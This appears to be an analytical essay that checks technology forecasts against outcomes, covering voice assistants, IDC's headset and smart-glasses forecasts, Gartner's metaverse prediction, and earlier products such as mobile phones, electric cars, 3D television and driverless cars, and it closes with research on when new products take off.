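Ng expected speech use to rise sharply once accuracy passed 99%. In a talk in Sydney, which CIO Australia's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition* reported, he said that most people underestimate the difference between 95% and 99%, and predicted that his audience would go from barely using speech to using it all the time. The arithmetic gives him some support. If each word has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-word request is fully correct about 60% of the time. At 99% per word, that rises to about 90%.

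But recognition was only one reason people kept typing. People speak about 150 words a minute and type 40, according to figures Search Engine Watch took from Meeker, so voice saves about three seconds on a three-word search. Only 30% of the American users in the same data gave speed as a main reason for using voice, while 61% said it was useful when their hands or eyes were busy. They mainly used it at home (43%), in the car (36%), on the go (19%) and at work (3%). Screens are inconvenient while driving or cooking, so voice added to screen use in those situations more than it replaced it.

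The office figure is low partly because people dislike talking to a device in front of others, which better speech recognition does not change. The consultancy PwC found that 74% of users spoke to their phone's assistant at home, even though it works anywhere, and people in its focus groups said that doing so in public "just looks weird".

Listening to answers is also slow, since a person can scan ten results on a screen but a speaker has to read them out in turn. Adviso argued that an answer of about 200 characters was enough for a cooking question but far from enough for choosing a mortgage. Assistants were also bad at understanding what people wanted, even when they recognised the words, and Forrester thought this contributed to the lack of searching. Progress in AI could remove this last obstacle, because it comes from the assistants' limited capability and not from people's unwillingness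 to speak.

SISTRIX ran the same survey in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017 (26,720 answers) and November 2019 (7,620 answers), and found no significant growth in the use of voice assistants. In the United States, 65% of respondents used at least one in 2019, the same share Meeker gave for American smartphone owners in 2016. The SISTRIX and Meeker surveys covered different groups of people, but their results show no sign of the sudden jump that Ng described.

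### The bet between Aroyo and Welty

In 2019 two AI researchers, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, bet on this question in *The AI Bookie*, a column in *AI Magazine* that publishes predictions precise enough to judge. Welty bet that the time people spend speaking to each device would never grow faster than linearly before 2025, and Aroyo bet that it would.

Ng's argument about accuracy, if correct, would have favoured Aroyo, because the trend would bend sharply upward once accuracy reached the threshold at which people switch to using speech all the time. The evidence about where people speak favoured Welty. If people mainly use speech when their hands are busy, each device gets a limited number of such moments a day, and better software won't create many more.

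Time per device was a good measure for the bet because it excludes growth that comes only from selling more devices. If a company sells four times as many speakers and owners still talk to each for two minutes a day, total speaking time quadruples but time per device stays the same. Time per device can even fall while voice use is spreading, because later buyers may be less keen or a household with three speakers may divide its requests among them. The measure also excludes time spent listening. The IAB document cites a finding that 71% of smart speaker owners were listening to more audio, but this doesn't show how much they were talking.

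The word "never" makes the bet harder for Welty than it looks. The six yearly figures for 2019 to 2024 give five yearly increases, and for growth never to speed up, each increase must be no larger than the one before. If the true trend were a straight line and the increases varied only at random, they would have a 1 in 120 chance of arriving in descending order. Unless a judge fitted a smooth curve first, Aroyo would almost certainly win because of random variation.

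No result for the bet seems to have been published. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, the editors of the series, mentioned it in a 2021 column without giving a result, and the column's index in Interactive AI Magazine lists none. They described a general way to settle their bets, by counting the papers at major AI conferences that support each side, but this would work poorly here because it measures what researchers think, not how long people talk.

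Amazon, Apple and Google could settle the question from their own logs, but none of them publishes speaking time per device. The SISTRIX surveys count users, not minutes, and cover only two dates, too few to show a change in the trend. The limited public evidence tends to support Welty, as use was flat from 2017 to 2019 and smart speaker ownership levelled off after 2022. The main reason for doubt is that, late in the period, ChatGPT and other AI assistants gained voice modes that could hold a real conversation.

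### Voice modes in 2025 and 2026

Those voice modes fixed much of the old problem of assistants misunderstanding speech. Yet ChatGPT's users rarely used its audio features, according to a former OpenAI employee who spoke to The Information and is cited in The Star's *OpenAI may want users to start interacting with AI in a different way* (2026). One former employee's remark is thin evidence, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to look into audio use, since it was reorganising its teams to build audio models for future devices.

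In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, a much better voice model. The programmer Simon Willison, who had several weeks of early access, called it very impressive in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). It can pass a difficult question to a stronger model and keep talking while it waits for the answer. Voice costs more to run than text, but OpenAI said costs had fallen enough to offer the new models to free users, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). With price and much of the quality gap removed as reasons not to speak, usage over the coming year will be a better test of people's preferences than any figures from 2016 to 2020.

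Amazon also rebuilt Alexa around large language models and launched it as Alexa+ in 2025, at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime subscription. Owners of the Echo Show, the Echo speaker with a screen, got it first. In Google's AI Mode, searches that include an image are rising more than 40% a month. Photographing a handbag to find out who makes it is the kind of search Ng described in 2014, and it requires a camera and a screen.

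Atty Eleti, who leads ChatGPT Voice, told reporters in July that "over time" the new models could make voice "kind of the primary interface to computing". Unlike Ng's forecast, Eleti's has no percentage or deadline, so no future survey could show it to be wrong.

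## Did headsets and smart glasses replace phones?

Headsets and smart glasses have not replaced phones. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, while IDC's March 2026 forecast implies a total of about 20 million headsets and smart glasses for 2026. IDC has counted headsets for about ten years and revised its forecast several times a year, so anyone can compare its old forecasts with its later counts. People who predicted the rise of voice search had no reliable count to start from.

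IDC's totals have covered different devices at different times, so comparing them takes care. Virtual reality (VR) headsets cover the eyes and show an artificial scene, and mixed reality headsets can also show the room around the wearer. Display glasses look more like ordinary glasses and put a screen or other images in front of the eyes. Display-less smart glasses, such as the Ray-Ban Meta, have speakers and often a camera and an AI assistant. IDC's headset tracker covers headsets and display glasses. Since 2025 IDC has also published totals that include display-less glasses.

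### IDC's long-range forecasts

In 2016 IDC forecast that worldwide revenue from virtual and augmented reality would rise from $5.2 billion that year to more than $162 billion in 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *VR/AR to reach $162 billion in worldwide revenues by 2020*. The total included consulting and the PCs that businesses bought to run headsets, and IDC expected about half of it to come from hardware. The forecast was far too high. IDC's later counts imply that vendors shipped about 5.8 million headsets in 2020, so $81 billion in hardware revenue would have been roughly $14,000 per headset.

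In March 2017, IDC predicted that shipments of augmented and virtual reality headsets would rise almost tenfold, from 10.1 million in 2016 to 99.4 million in 2021 (*Worldwide augmented and virtual reality headset market expected to grow*, 2017). Road to VR, an industry news site, called this "very optimistic" but thought it might give the industry an attainable target. IDC cut the 2021 figure that September and again in December (*Virtual Reality Moves from the Pocket to the PC and Console*, 2017). It published longer-range forecasts in 2018 (*Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018*) and in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

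| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast | Shipped | Forecast ÷ shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 million | 11.2 million | 8.9 |
| September 2017 | 2021 | 81.2 million | 11.2 million | 7.3 |
| December 2017 | 2021 | 59.2 million | 11.2 million | 5.3 |
| March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 million | 8.8 million | 7.8 |
| March 2020 | 2024 | 76.7 million | about 7.4 million | about 10 |

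The 2024 figure comes from applying IDC's reported growth rates for 2023 and 2024 to its 2022 count. IDC's tablet forecast was closer, at two and a half times the actual number.

Part of the gap comes from a change in what vendors were selling. IDC (2017) estimated that phone-based viewers, which are holders with lenses that turn a phone into a headset, made up about 59% of that year's headset shipments. Phone makers had bundled the viewers with new phones, and when they stopped, few people bought one separately. Some of the early demand that IDC extrapolated in its March 2017 forecast therefore came from people who were buying a phone.

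Excluding the viewers from the forecast barely changes the result. IDC expected them to make up 9.9% of the 68.9 million devices in 2022, which leaves about 62 million others, still seven times what vendors actually shipped. Shipments of these other devices grew for a while, from roughly 4 million in 2017 to about 11 million in 2021. That is some 30% a year, which is fast for a consumer product but far slower than IDC had expected.

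### The rise that kept moving

AR/VR headset shipments grew 92.1% in 2021, and Meta's Quest 2 made up 78% of them, according to IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*. Many buyers were at home during the pandemic with money to spend. In March 2022 IDC forecast that shipments would rise another 46.9% that year, to nearly 16.5 million, but vendors shipped 8.8 million, according to *VR headset shipments fell further than expected last year* (Wood, 2023).

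IDC usually attributed a disappointing year to a temporary problem. IDC (2022) cited a tough economy and rising prices. IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) also cited the economy, and IDC's *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (2023) mentioned pressure on household budgets. IDC's *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* (2024) cited the weak economy again, and IDC (2025) expected some companies to delay their launches.

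IDC kept forecasting a steep rise for the following year, which would make sense if only a temporary problem were holding the market back. But the reasons it gave for the 2022 fall, as quoted by Wood, also included "a lack of mass market adoption from consumers", which a better economy would not necessarily fix.

| Year | Earlier forecast of growth | Later forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
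| 2022 | +46.9% (March 2022) | −12.8% (December 2022) | −20.9% |
| 2023 | +31.5% (December 2022) | −8.3% (December 2023) | −23.5% |
| 2024 | +46.4% (December 2023) | −1.5% (September 2024) | +10% |
| 2025 | +41.4% (September 2024) | −12% (March 2025) | fell |
| 2026 | +87% (March 2025) | +9.5% (after June 2026) | not yet known |
| 2027 | +78.6% (after June 2026) | none yet | not yet known |

The newest forecasts in the table, from IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, repeat the pattern. IDC now expects shipments to rise 9.5% in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of 87%, and 78.6% in 2027. The year 2024 was a partial exception because IDC cut its forecast too far and shipments grew slightly. That growth was still less than a quarter of what IDC had originally expected.

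IDC overestimated 2023 shipments even when the year was almost over. On 20 December 2023 it expected 8.1 million, but the 23.5% fall it reported three months later implies about 6.7 million.

The table compares the forecast that IDC published each March for the same year with a forecast of no change, in millions of units.

| Year | No change from last year | IDC's March forecast | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
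| 2020 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.4 |

Assuming no change was closer than the analysts' forecasts in all four years. It would have failed badly in 2021, when shipments nearly doubled. But analysts with quarterly sales data and knowledge of upcoming products should have been able to beat it at least once in those four years.

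IDC based its forecasts largely on product launches. Simply extending the trend would have predicted a decline, since shipments had fallen the previous year. In March 2023, IDC expected new headsets from Sony, Apple, Meta and ByteDance's Pico to drive growth. By December, it reported that the Sony and Meta headsets had been well received but sales were still falling. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to early sales tend to set the ceiling too low, whereas IDC kept assuming that a mass market was about to arrive. Its clients include companies that sell these devices, which may have encouraged optimism.

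Apple's Vision Pro is the one case where IDC was clearly too cautious. In December 2023, IDC expected Apple to ship fewer than 200,000 headsets in 2024 because of the high price. Apple took 5.2% of that year's shipments, which works out to nearly 400,000. Interest had faded by the second quarter of 2026, when Apple had 2.6% of mixed reality shipments, or about 13,000 headsets.

### A change in the headline total

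In September 2025, IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) forecast growth of 39.2% for the year, to 14.3 million units. Six months earlier, IDC had predicted a 12% fall. The new total included display-less smart glasses, which the earlier forecast had left out. IDC expected these to grow 247.5% in 2025. Without them, the forecast leaves between 4 and 5 million headsets and display glasses, at least a third fewer than in 2024 and a much steeper fall than the 12% predicted earlier.

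IDC's 2025 forecast for the larger group was good. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, put actual growth slightly higher than the forecast, which implies about 14.8 million units. They forecast growth of 33.5% in 2026, to nearly 20 million units, and then 26.5% a year to 2030, which would bring annual units to about 51 million. The accuracy of the 2025 forecast is limited evidence for the later figures, since IDC made it in September, when it already had data for half the year.

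The rival research firm Omdia has been more cautious about headsets and display glasses. In June 2026 it forecast that shipments would fall 12% this year, to 6.2 million, and then rise 4.8% in 2027, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). IDC forecasts growth of 78.6% in 2027 for much the same devices. Omdia's 2026 forecast may still be too high. It counted only 1.9 million shipments in the first half, down 38.7% from a year earlier, so second-half shipments would have to rise about 9% year on year to reach 6.2 million.

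### Who said glasses would replace phones, and by when?

The most quoted prediction came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In September 2024, just after Meta showed Orion, its prototype augmented reality glasses, he said that smart glasses would be "the next major computing platform". The FPS Review reproduces a post from 29 September that turned this into a prediction that glasses would replace phones by 2030. Xataka On's headline also gave 2030.

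Zuckerberg's own forecast was weaker than the version with the 2030 deadline. He expected that "probably sometime in the 2030s" people would still carry a phone but leave it put away more of the time. He also said that a new platform doesn't usually replace the old one, and gave the phone and the PC as his example. Ng's forecast about speech and images similarly lost its conditions as people repeated it. The 2030 deadline is about four years away, and that version looks very unlikely to come true. Zuckerberg's actual forecast could come true as late as 2039, and scoring it requires deciding how much less people would have to use their phones.

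In 2025 he went further and wrote that devices like glasses "will become our primary computing devices", as quoted in Newser's *We May Be Headed Toward Post-Smartphone World*. This predicts that glasses will replace phones as the primary device, but it gives no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

Wood reports a more measurable forecast from the Next G Alliance, an industry group for future mobile networks. In 2023 it said a billion extended reality devices (headsets and glasses) could be in use by 2030 if a long list of technical requirements were met. IDC's counts and forecasts for 2021 to 2030 add up to about 220 million devices, including display-less glasses, which is less than a quarter of that number even if no owner ever threw one away.

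According to a 2017 Road to VR article, IDC expected in 2011 that Microsoft's Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS by 2015. Windows Phone had collapsed by 2017.

Ubrani and Llamas make a narrower replacement forecast, that display glasses will outsell VR and mixed reality headsets by 2027, and it is on course to come true early. In the second quarter of 2026 vendors shipped 505,000 display glasses and 548,000 headsets, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026), and IDC now expects display glasses to take more than half of the market for the whole year. People use display glasses for much the same things as headsets, mainly games and video, and the glasses are lighter.

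### Gartner's hour a day in the metaverse

In February 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gartner (2022) forecast that by 2026, 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, socialising or entertainment. Gartner defined the metaverse as a shared virtual space that people could reach from any device, including tablets, with an economy that ran on digital currencies and non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership).

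Gartner's forecast covered a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people. From 2021 to mid-2026, vendors shipped fewer than 60 million headsets and smart glasses, according to IDC. Even if every device were used for an hour a day, their users would make up under 3% of the people in the forecast. The forecast could therefore come true only through phones, tablets, PCs and games consoles.

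With less than a month of 2026 left, Gartner's forecast has failed by the company's own definition. Hundreds of millions of people play online games in shared virtual worlds, but Gartner said that people were already doing these things "in separate environments" in 2022 and predicted that they would move into a single one. No such environment has anything like two billion users. A looser definition could count some of the gamers, but the forecast would then be partly about video games, which were popular before 2022.

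Gartner based its forecast partly on the popularity of virtual events over the previous 18 months, when the pandemic kept many people from meeting in person. This was close to naive trend extrapolation, because the cause of the trend was already weakening. According to Wood, Meta made a similar mistake by assuming that people would go on doing everything online, and then cut thousands of jobs. Zuckerberg hasn't given up on the idea. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 he said glasses would blend the physical and digital worlds, and that the "whole metaverse vision" would prove extremely important.

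### Sales in late 2026

Headset shipments are falling. Shipments of Meta's Quest line fell 42.3% in 2025, according to Ubrani and Llamas, and shipments of all VR and mixed reality headsets fell 23.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Omdia's figures in *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (Sellers, 2026) imply that headset shipments roughly halved in that period. Part of the reason is that AI companies are buying so many chips that memory prices have risen. Meta passed the extra cost on in April by raising the price of its Quest 3 headsets.

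Smart glasses without displays have done much better. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, launched the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023. Vendors shipped 2.7 million pairs of glasses without displays in 2024 and about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026).

Research firms disagree about how fast the category is growing. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) reports the highest figure, from Counterpoint Research. Omdia's count comes from EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), and the IDC row is the sum of that firm's two quarterly counts.

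| Firm | Devices counted | First half of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Display-less audio and camera glasses | about 4.7 million | about 93% |
| Omdia | AI glasses | 4.2 million | 127% |
| Counterpoint | AI glasses, 96% of them display-less | no total given | 263% |

Extending the Counterpoint rate for three years would multiply projected sales by 48, while extending the IDC rate would multiply them by about seven. Both rates cover the same six months of a young market, and they differ largely because the firms define and count the glasses differently. Much of the growth also depends on Meta, to which Omdia attributes 3.4 million of its 4.2 million units.

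Growth has slowed sharply during the year, from 167% in the first quarter to 54% in the second by IDC's count, according to TMTPost's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026). In China, shipments of display-less glasses fell 35.4% in the second quarter.

EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported a 20% rise in wearables revenue for the third quarter. That figure measures revenue rather than units and includes hearing glasses as well as AI glasses, so it isn't exactly comparable with the IDC series. But *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report published by KSL, also found that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta had slowed.

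Even at 4.7 million in half a year, display-less glasses sell fewer than one pair for every hundred phones.

### Are glasses just early?

Supporters of smart glasses can reply that the product is only a few years old. Mobile phones also looked like an expensive supplement to landlines at first, and many American households later gave up their landlines. Google plans to launch AI glasses by the end of 2026, and Meta reportedly plans full augmented reality glasses by 2027. IDC's headset record is weak evidence against this reply, because IDC was wrong about devices that cover the face, while people who bought Ray-Ban Metas wanted something they could wear outdoors.

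The reply is weak because most of the growth comes from glasses that couldn't replace a phone. A display-less pair can take a photo, play music or answer a question aloud, but it can't show a map, a video or a page of messages, and it relies on a paired phone for much of what it does. Most display glasses need another device too. Tethered models, which plug into a phone, computer or console and act as its screen, account for nearly all of this year's growth in Omdia's count of display glasses. Omdia expects vendors to ship 900,000 tethered pairs in 2026 and only 93,000 standalone ones, mostly to companies and developers. Only standalone glasses could make a phone unnecessary, and phone makers sell at least 10,000 phones for each standalone pair.

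Sales of standalone display glasses would therefore be the best early evidence for the reply. Selling several million a year to ordinary consumers by 2028 would be a good sign, since Omdia expects even tethered display glasses to reach only 3.8 million by 2030. Selling another ten million pairs of Ray-Ban Metas would show only that people like them as a phone accessory.

The total market gives a rougher test. If all headsets and glasses sell about 20 million units in 2026, annual sales would have to grow 55% a year to reach a billion in 2035, or 35% a year to reach it in 2039, the end of Zuckerberg's range. At the 26.5% a year that IDC expects to 2030, sales would not reach a billion until about 2043, and IDC's long-range forecasts have been far too high. The 2026 forecast can be checked early next year. Vendors shipped 7.1 million units in the first half, so reaching 20 million requires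 nearly 13 million in the second, about a fifth more than a year earlier if IDC hasn't revised its older counts. That is possible, particularly with new products on sale for the holidays.

Smart glasses may also face more regulation as they become more common. In October 2026, Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places, including parks, beaches, schools and museums, and European data protection authorities recommended clearer signals when a pair is recording. People can put a phone away in such places, but those who have prescription lenses in their smart glasses may need to keep them on.

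Even large sales of headsets and glasses wouldn't show that they were replacing phones. Vendors shipped 144.5 million tablets in 2012, about seven times this year's expected total for headsets and glasses, and people kept buying PCs. A replacement claim would also need evidence about phones, such as owners of display glasses starting to leave their phones at home or no longer upgrading them.

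## Why did some products beat their forecasts and others stall?

Products that beat their forecasts usually became much cheaper and worked with things their buyers already had. Those that stalled usually required people to give up something that worked, or to wait for content, other users or a regulator. The six cases below fit this explanation but can't test it, because people remember them for how wrong their forecasts were.

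Two of the forecasts came from the telephone company AT&T. The others came from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, the television research firm DisplaySearch, the consultancy PwC, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

| Product | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | AT&T, by 1981: 900,000 US subscribers in 2000 | 109 million |
| Electric cars | BloombergNEF, 2018: 11 million sold worldwide in 2025 | about 20 million |
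| Picturephone | AT&T, about 1970: a million sets in use by 1980 | about 500 at the peak |
| 3D television | DisplaySearch, 2010: 64 million sets sold in 2018 | the main makers had stopped producing them |
| E-books | PwC, 2013: US revenue of $8.2 billion in 2017, ahead of print | about $2 billion, far behind print |
| Driverless cars | Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | January 2026, with people supervising |

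AT&T's forecasts were about 120 times too low for mobile phones and about 2,000 times too high for the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera.

### Who forecast 900,000 mobile phones?

Writers often tell this story without a source, and they disagree about who made the forecast. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says the consultancy McKinsey advised AT&T in 1980 that mobile phones were not worth pursuing. *The Development of Cellular Phones*, an encyclopedia article, credits the forecast to AT&T itself and dates it to 1983. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credit Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

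*McCaw/AT&T History* gives the most specific account. In 1981 Craig McCaw, who ran a modest regional cable television company, found the projection in documents AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. Intrigued, he went into the mobile business. If this account is right, the forecast can't date from 1983. McKinsey or Bell Labs may still have produced the number that AT&T filed, so it is safest to call it an AT&T forecast made by 1981.

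In November 1980 the magazine Electronic Business published Motorola's projection of 207,399 wireless phones in ten large US markets in 2000, according to Time's *Shocker*. It isn't clear whether the number meant subscribers, sales that year or total sales. The whole country had 109 million users in 2000, which Time calls 400 times the estimate, though it is actually more than 500 times. Both ratios overstate the error because the forecast covered only ten markets. But even if those markets held only a tenth of the country's users, the forecast was about 50 times too low.

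Neither company had a sales trend to extend, because widespread commercial service began only after the FCC's licence lottery in 1983. Subscriber numbers for the older radiotelephones would have been a misleading guide, because they reflected the system's limited capacity rather than demand. That service began in St Louis with six channels, later cut to three, and American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* describes constant busy signals and waiting lists wherever it was offered.

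*Time* suggests that Motorola did not foresee how far mass production would cut prices, or how much competition would follow the break-up of AT&T. A mobile phone cost $2,500 in 1984, according to *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (Yuan, 2020). Early users complained mainly about heavy batteries, short battery life and lack of privacy, all of which engineers could work on. Mobile phones could also call any landline, so the first buyers did not have to wait for other people to get one.

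Simple trend extrapolation did fairly well once sales were under way. Dataquest (1996) counted 23.6 million US cellular subscribers in 1994 and 32.1 million in 1995. Adding 8.5 million a year gives about 75 million in 2000, and repeating the 36% growth each year gives about 150 million. The actual figure was 109 million, between the two projections, as happens with a product on an S-curve that has not yet flattened.

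### Electric cars

In 2018, BloombergNEF forecast that electric car sales, including plug-in hybrids, would grow by about 33% a year from 1.1 million in 2017. They grew by about 44% a year. Sales had been growing by more than 50% a year before the forecast, and even 50% annual growth would have brought them to 28 million in 2025. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, while this simple extrapolation would have been too high by a factor of 1.4.

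Falling battery costs helped electric car sales, and so did governments, above all China's, which subsidised the cars and required manufacturers to make them. Buyers could use existing roads, and many could charge at home.

Electric cars did not beat every forecast, though. In 2011 the Obama administration set a goal of a million electric cars on American roads by 2015, and the Department of Energy supported it by adding up the manufacturers' production plans. Americans had bought about 400,000 by the deadline and reached a million in 2018. Electric cars therefore belong on a list of products that beat their forecasts if it uses the 2018 global forecast, but not if it uses the 2011 American one.

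### Three products that stalled

AT&T began commercial Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month. Customers could make video calls only to each other, so a buyer on a network of 500 sets could call 499 people and would know few of them. Many people also did not want callers to see them. AT&T gave up on the service in the 1970s. Video calling became common decades later, once people had cameras in phones and laptops they had bought for other reasons.

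Sales of 3D televisions initially ran well ahead of the forecast. DisplaySearch expected a steady climb to 64 million sets in 2018, but manufacturers had already shipped more than 40 million in 2012. Most of those buyers wanted a large new television, and 3D came with the better models, so shipments were a poor measure of demand for 3D, just as phone-based viewers were for headsets. Viewers had to wear special glasses and found little to watch. The sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and Samsung, LG and Sony had all stopped making 3D sets by 2017.

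E-books found a lasting market, but it was much smaller than PwC expected. In 2013 PwC forecast that American e-book revenue would pass print revenue by 2017. Instead, publishers' e-book revenue stopped growing by about 2014 and then fell to about $2 billion, while print held up. The publishers' figures leave out most self-published books, which sell heavily as e-books, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. Large publishers raised e-book prices after regaining control of them, which removed a reason to switch from print. But print books were already cheap and durable and needed no battery, and many readers preferred them.

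### Driverless cars in 2026

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself completely from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (CleanTechnica, 2026). That did not happen until January 2026, when the investor Alex Roy and two companions travelled 3,081 miles in a Model S in just over 58 hours, including ten hours of charging, according to *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026). The car did all the driving, and the system switched off only once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident.

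Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft, predicted in 2019 that a self-driving car would make a coast-to-coast trip by 2025. The Tesla owner David Moss made one at the end of 2025. Supercar Blondie quotes his post of 31 December announcing a 2,732-mile drive from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, with no interventions. Moss used software that Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (Tesla, *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, 2026). Horvitz was right if "by 2025" includes that year and the car could have a supervising driver. If the deadline was the start of 2025, he was wrong by a year.

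A single successful trip is also weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a car needs help at random once every 2,000 miles on average. It would have about a 26% chance of covering 2,732 miles without help, so a few determined owners would soon succeed. Moss's unbroken run of more than 12,000 miles is better evidence, because such a car would go that far only about once in 400 attempts. But Moss was the first person outside Tesla to pass 10,000 miles, so his record is the best among many drivers and may be far from typical.

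*Self-driving car bets* (2023) describes a bet with a clearer standard, made at even odds in early 2016, that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. It concedes defeat and estimates that reaching ten cities would take at least another couple of years. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and operated in 15 cities by late October. The service therefore reached ten cities about three years after the deadline. The forecast also missed under the rule Fye and colleagues used, which would have allowed a little over two years.

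Waymo's service is now substantial, though growth is uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year before, but that its third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's. Almost 48% of its miles had no passenger aboard. Waymo reported six collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact, its lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million.

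Remote staff still helped the cars about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that when San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks also points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that needed no driver, but people now use it for a taxi service. This change in meaning can make a 2016 forecast look more successful today.

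### What each friction did

Much of the delay to driverless cars occurred because the technology did not yet work. In 2017 no Tesla could cross the country unaided, so customers had no driverless Tesla to adopt. The six adoption frictions below account for the rest of the delay and for most of what happened to the other products.

An older product that is good enough mainly limits the share of people who will eventually adopt the new one. If 80% of readers are content with paper, e-books will level off near 20% however quickly they improve. If almost everyone is content with the older product, the new one fails to catch on at all. This happened to 3D television because ordinary television already had a good picture and didn't require glasses.

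Switching costs usually delay adoption, because a buyer pays them once and they shrink as the old equipment wears out. If installing a home charger costs $1,500 and an electric car saves its owner $500 a year, the savings cover the charger in three years. But for someone who rents a flat with no parking space, no saving will be enough unless there are public chargers nearby. Without them, the need for a charger reduces the number of people who will ever switch.

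A product can stall because it lacks content or other people to use it with. Broadcasters did not want to pay for 3D programmes that few people watched, and few people would watch 3D without programmes. The Picturephone had the same kind of problem, because customers needed to call people who also had a set. If customers will keep paying only when at least 5% of the people they call have a set, a network that reaches 4% will lose members until it disappears, while one that reaches 6% can grow without further help. A company willing to pay for the early years can keep this problem from stopping the product, though it will still delay it.

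Social norms have so far delayed products or restricted where people use them. Reluctance to talk to a device in public limited the use of voice assistants, and restrictions on camera glasses in some places may limit their use too. Norms can change, as they did for video calls. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) provides some evidence from a larger sample of 16 products in 31 countries. Culture and wealth both influenced how long a product took to take off, and products took off fastest in Japan and Norway.

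Replacement cycles only delay adoption, but the delay can be long. If cars last 15 years and every new car sold from tomorrow were electric, two-thirds of the cars on the road five years later would still burn fuel. Electric cars can therefore reach a forecast share of sales many years before they reach the same share of cars in use. 3D televisions arrived soon after many households had bought flat high-definition sets, so those households had little reason to buy again. But the replacement cycle also helped 3D shipments, because people who needed a new television got the feature whether they wanted it or not.

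Rules and liability usually delay a product, and sometimes drive a company out of the market. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Waymo needed approval from California's regulator to expand to 18 counties, and received it in August 2026. Liability also explains part of the gap between Tesla and Waymo. A driver who supervises the software is generally responsible for the car, but a company that removes the driver takes on that responsibility. Rules can also speed adoption. American buyers rushed to buy electric cars before a federal tax credit ended in September 2025, and sales fell sharply the next quarter.

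### When do new products take off?

Once a product has succeeded or failed, it is easy to credit a price cut or blame a missing partner. A larger sample can show whether products really need a lower price before they sell well. The best-known test is *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997), which studied "take-off", the sudden jump in sales that often comes early in the life of a new household durable. Sales rose by more than 400% on average, or at least fivefold. If a product sold 10,000 units, then 12,000, then 14,000, a linear forecast for the next year is 16,000, but a typical take-off would bring 70,000.

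Golder and Tellis found that managers knew little about this pattern and tended to forecast linear growth. Sixteen types of product launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch on average, when 1.7% of households owned the product and the price had fallen to 63% of its original level. Products launched before the war had taken 18 years. Many took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100, in the money of the time. A mobile phone still cost $2,500 in 1984, well above all three prices.

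This supports the view that falling prices matter, but it doesn't show how much. As Golder and Tellis acknowledge, companies may cut prices because sales are already rising and they can make the product more cheaply. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) offers a rival explanation, that sales jump after new companies enter the market and improve on a product's primitive first versions. Woo and Magee report that the study found take-off more strongly related to the entry of new firms than to price cuts. The mobile phone fits both explanations, since competition increased while prices fell.

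Woo and Magee found that products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster in their sample. The link weakened as the products became common, and the technologies kept improving at the same pace even when adoption slowed. Woo and Magee conclude that adoption slowed because the market was filling up.

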